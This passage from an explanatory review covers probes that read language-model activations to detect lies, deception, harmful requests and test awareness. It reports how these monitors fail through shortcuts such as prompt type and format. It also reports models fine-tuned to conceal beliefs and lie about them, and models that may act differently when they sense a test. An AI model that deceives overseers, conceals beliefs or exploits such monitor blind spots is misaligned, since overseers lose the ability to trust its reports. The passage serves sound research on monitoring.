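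Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a classifier relies on a shortcut, and a search with no false alarms finds nothing. If the search detects 79% of shortcuts, as Ibarra and colleagues' score did with spikes, the chance falls from 50% to 0.21/1.21, or about 17%. If it detects only 30% of natural shortcuts, the chance falls to 0.70/1.70, or about 41%, and the auditor has learned little. Nobody has measured the detection rate for natural shortcuts, but an auditor can roughly estimate it by planting several cues of the kind they are worried about in a copy of the training data, with realistic exceptions, and counting how many the search finds.

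## Do classifiers trained on a language model's activations measure what they claim to?

A probe is itself a classifier, so it can learn a shortcut just as an X-ray network can. Researchers train probes on the activations of language models to detect properties that may not be obvious from the text, such as whether an answer is deceptive. The usual design is a linear probe:

1. Collect two sets of texts, such as honest and deceptive answers, and run them through the language model.
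2. Record the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the answer. Each text becomes a list of d numbers, h.
3. Fit a logistic regression, normally with an ℓ2 penalty. This gives a list of weights w and a constant b, so that the score w·h + b tends to be positive for deceptive answers and negative for honest ones.
4. Compute the same score for new texts, and flag those above a threshold.

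A classifier can easily fit its training set when the activations have many dimensions. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used 1,200 training examples per dataset and language models whose activations had between 1,152 and 5,376 dimensions. Giving every example a chosen score means solving 1,200 equations, one per example. With 2,560 dimensions there are 2,561 unknowns, counting b, so a solution generally exists even if the labels are random.

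Testing a classifier on held-out examples can reveal that it memorised its training data, but not that it relies on a difference between the two sets of texts other than the one it is meant to measure, such as topic, length, wording or format. This also applies to classifiers trained on a language model's activations, which can contain traces of all these properties. An ℓ2 penalty does not make the classifier single out the intended property, because a very strong penalty makes the weights reflect every difference between the average activations of the two classes.

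### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran an early test of this problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt a truth detector by Azaria and Mitchell, who had collected about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, such as animals, inventions and scientific facts. The probes were small nonlinear networks with several layers, and they took their input from the language model LLaMA 30b. Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on a topic missing from the training data, then on negated statements from that topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three layers of the language model.

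| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a statement and its negation the same answer, so an accuracy of 82% on the original statements would become 18% on their negations. The probes scored 37–41% on the negations, which suggests that they partly ignored the word. For the last column, the researchers added the topic's original statements and the other topic's negated ones to the training data, but the probes still did only a little better than guessing.

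Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a property that coincided with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed". Adding negated statements can help rule out the first property, but the second is harder to rule out because researchers can train only on statements whose truth they know, and most of those are commonly believed.

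They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It searches for a probe that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. At one layer, the resulting probe had learned to detect negation. It gave original statements an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each were true, so its accuracy was 55%.

Later work suggests that the failure depends partly on the layer. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), when probes were trained on simple statements without "not", those from layer 4 onwards scored almost perfectly on similar statements. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near zero, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from middle layers did well on both kinds of statement, but the ordinary test score did not show this difference between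 layers.

Probes also transfer poorly between some kinds of truth and lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one trained on a particular kind of lie had an AUC of about 0.28 on a benchmark of other kinds of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that truthfulness has a different direction in the activations for each task. However, a probe trained on all the kinds of data in the *Truthfulness Spectrum* experiments did well on all of them, so a common direction may exist even when a narrow training set is not enough to find it.

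### Deception, or an instruction to deceive?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive instead of false statements, using a method described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The language model processes the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe's input leaves out the last five tokens, so it may end at "The blue whale is the", before the words that make the sentence true or false. The two classes therefore have the same topic, wording and length, and differ only in the instruction.

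These probes had AUCs above 0.96 in different situations, such as when a model concealed insider trading. They also reportedly caught 96% of deceptive answers in a role-playing test, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code had set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score for each answer. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The AUC is unaffected because it does not depend on a threshold.

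Transfer was weaker when Natarajan and colleagues tried the same instructions on another language model, Gemma 2 9B, and ten datasets. The AUC averaged 0.689 and was only 0.374 on one dataset from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as true. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain something that separated the classes.

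Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They infer that the probes detect intent and that different kinds of deception need different probes. Using the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, but they chose these probes after seeing the results, so the gain would be smaller in use.

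A probe may instead detect the instruction. In one of Kumar's datasets, a prompt told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the prompt determined the label. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer. This made almost no difference to the probes' performance. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.998 for examples with a confirmed lie and 0.999 for those without one. Kumar notes that the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive or just the type of prompt. Either way, a high score does not show that the answer is false.

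Kumar also tested each probe on two other kinds of deception. The table gives the AUC on the largest model, with 27 billion parameters.

| Training data | Instructed false answers | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the new data did not help. Kumar concludes that the kinds of deception occupy different regions of the activations. But each probe may also have learned a cue specific to its own dataset. The scores of 0.15 and 0.22 fit this explanation well, because a cue that indicates deception in one dataset and honesty in another would produce scores below 0.5, while unrelated directions would more often give scores near 0.5.

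Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on lies that the models had not been prompted to tell. They fine-tuned two Qwen models to produce 13 versions, each with something to conceal. For example, one version treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that a denial was a lie, they kept only answers where the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief.

The median balanced accuracy of probes built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these fine-tuned ones. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers.) The AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was a threshold that no longer suited the data. The probes also did badly when the model was only prompted, not fine-tuned, to conceal the user's gender, so at least some of the drop came from the kind of lie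 rather than from the fine-tuning.

### Harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of seven language models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. Each training set combined one collection of harmful requests with one collection of ordinary instructions. The source alone therefore determined the label, and q was zero, as in the COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues built from two sources.

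The probes were 98.8% to 100% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections as their training data. They detected between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two new collections. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of ordinary requests from a new collection, so their main error was missing harmful requests.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to make harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. The dangerous words were gone, so the phrasing alone must have triggered the other classifications. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Individual words also mattered. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming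 words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

A naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original collections. Wang, Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes also used surface patterns. The edited requests are better evidence, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

### Test awareness

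A language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, which would make test results a poor guide to ordinary use. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real requests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines whether such probes only recognise the format of benchmark questions.

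She trained a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using benchmark questions and user requests of similar length. For a second probe, she added to this training data the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark, labelled as tests, and user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, labelled as ordinary use. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

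| Probe | Benchmark questions | Benchmark dialogue openings | User requests | Rewritten user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly followed the format, even though it had an ℓ2 penalty and the lengths were matched. It is less clear that this was an error, because a question with four lettered options is reasonable evidence of a test. The opening line of an everyday conversation contains little sign of a test, so it is suspicious that the other probe was right on 100% of the dialogue openings. Its test examples came from the same four sources as its training examples, so it may have learned to recognise each source.

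Tests on new data have given weaker results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes by how well they predicted when a language model would output a particular marker. The best had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Four directions computed from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these directions scored 0.931 on one benchmark and below 0.5 on another, so testing on only one dataset could have been very misleading.

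### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe could be memorising its labels. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

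Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A high value means the probe does well on the real task but has limited ability to memorise.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

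The 1,000-unit probe was no better than the others at the real task but far better at memorising. Dropout and early stopping did not reliably improve selectivity, but a suitable weight penalty could. Hewitt and Liang add that regularising just enough to close the gap between training and test accuracy does not ensure selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a control score reflects only the probe, because the activations also affect how easily a probe can learn the random labels. Hewitt and Liang found a related effect when they used the same kind of linear probe on two layers of ELMo. Its selectivity was 26.0 points on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. They suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

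Selectivity does not usually reveal a shortcut, for the same reason that shuffling the labels did not reveal one in the X-ray audit. A probe that measures only answer length and a probe that detects deception could both score 98% on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, so both would have a selectivity of about 48 points.

Researchers who suspect a particular cue can adapt the control to test for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could score well by recognising their position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position, much like the confounder test that shuffles labels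 within each gender. All 50 real probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 on one language model and 0.263 on another. Position alone does not explain these results, although another cue still could.

### Better training data and baselines

A probe can be compared with a classifier given only the text, which takes little compute and is much like the hypothesis-only test for sentence pairs. A common version uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that appear in fewer texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a text-only classifier and always guessing the most common label.

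Some successful probes do little better than a classifier trained only on the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studied answers that tell users what they want to hear. A text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, which was 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes that predicted a model's decision before it had reasoned were only slightly better than a text-only classifier. Their advantage was much larger after the model had reasoned, which suggests that the activations had gained information not available from the prompt.

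The text-only classifier must be given all the text that the language model was given. Kumar's classifier had an AUC between about 0.48 and 0.56 on instructed false answers, compared with at least 0.998 for the probes. It was evidently not given the prompts, since the instruction to answer falsely would have revealed the label. The answers' wording therefore revealed little, but the probes may still have relied on the prompt.

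*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts matched for task, style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt suggested a test and the other suggested ordinary use. Matching the prompts should prevent a probe from using topic or length, but the two versions must still differ in some words. A probe could learn to recognise words like "benchmark", so it also needs testing on prompts that suggest a test in other ways.

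Training on several unrelated datasets makes any one dataset's quirks less useful. Kumar had models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk and poetry. Probes trained without these styles fell to chance on the largest model. After training on four of the styles, probes had an average AUC of about 0.98 on the other four. Because the labels still came from prompts, this shows that the probes can work across styles, but not that they detect deception. To test for a confound like this, which the datasets share, researchers need to hold out a dataset labelled in another way.

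Training a probe on more varied data does not always make it more accurate. Cooney and colleagues retrained their version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on a wider range of deceptive instructions. Its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, though accuracy improved on some language models.

### Tests in which truth and the cue conflict

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three test sets that work like a conflict group. In each, a cue that normally accompanies truth accompanies falsehood instead.

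| Suspected cue | How the test reverses it |
|---|---|
| How likely the model is to give the answer | Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes more likely |
| Agreement with a character's beliefs | The prompt assigns the model a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
| Following instructions | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets; the wrong answer is "[11]" and the right one is "(13)" |

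They tested eight earlier probes, and every one failed at least one of the three tests. They then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three. The training data directly addressed the instruction-following cue, so the results on the other two tests are better evidence that the probe generalises.

The researchers also collected 8,916 answers from three language models, some given as an ordinary assistant and others in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, the role in the prompt revealed whether the answer was true, so they placed both true and false answers after the same role prompt. Many of the earlier probes did particularly badly on this version.

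These tests require a decision about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count as a lie any answer that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the answer fits a role the model is playing. A developer who wants to permit fiction might want a different probe. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, points out that some language models can also deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe could therefore measure truth perfectly and still miss this kind of deception.

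### Where probes have worked

Some probes detect more than a text-only classifier can. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for detecting positive or negative sentiment, against 0.83 for TF-IDF. Phrases like "not bad" help explain the difference, because their meaning depends on how the words combine. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe on artificial conversations that did much better than a word-based classifier on separate evaluation datasets. This is stronger evidence than a high score on more artificial conversations, though both classifiers might still miss a cue that the datasets share.

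Inputs in deployment can differ from the training data in ways that have little to do with what a probe is meant to measure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on very long inputs and conversations with many turns. A developer therefore needs to test a probe on inputs of the length and kind it will receive in deployment, even if it has already generalised to new topics.

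Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on 31 language models and several kinds of prompted lie, and found that the detectors did better on more capable models. One of their own probes uses the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question "did you lie?" On the models trained to conceal something, its median balanced accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the earlier probe. They consider this too low to support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe that detects something associated with lying, rather than lying itself, could still help auditors choose which answers to investigate, as long as they check the flagged answers in other ways and do not treat a low score as proof of honesty.
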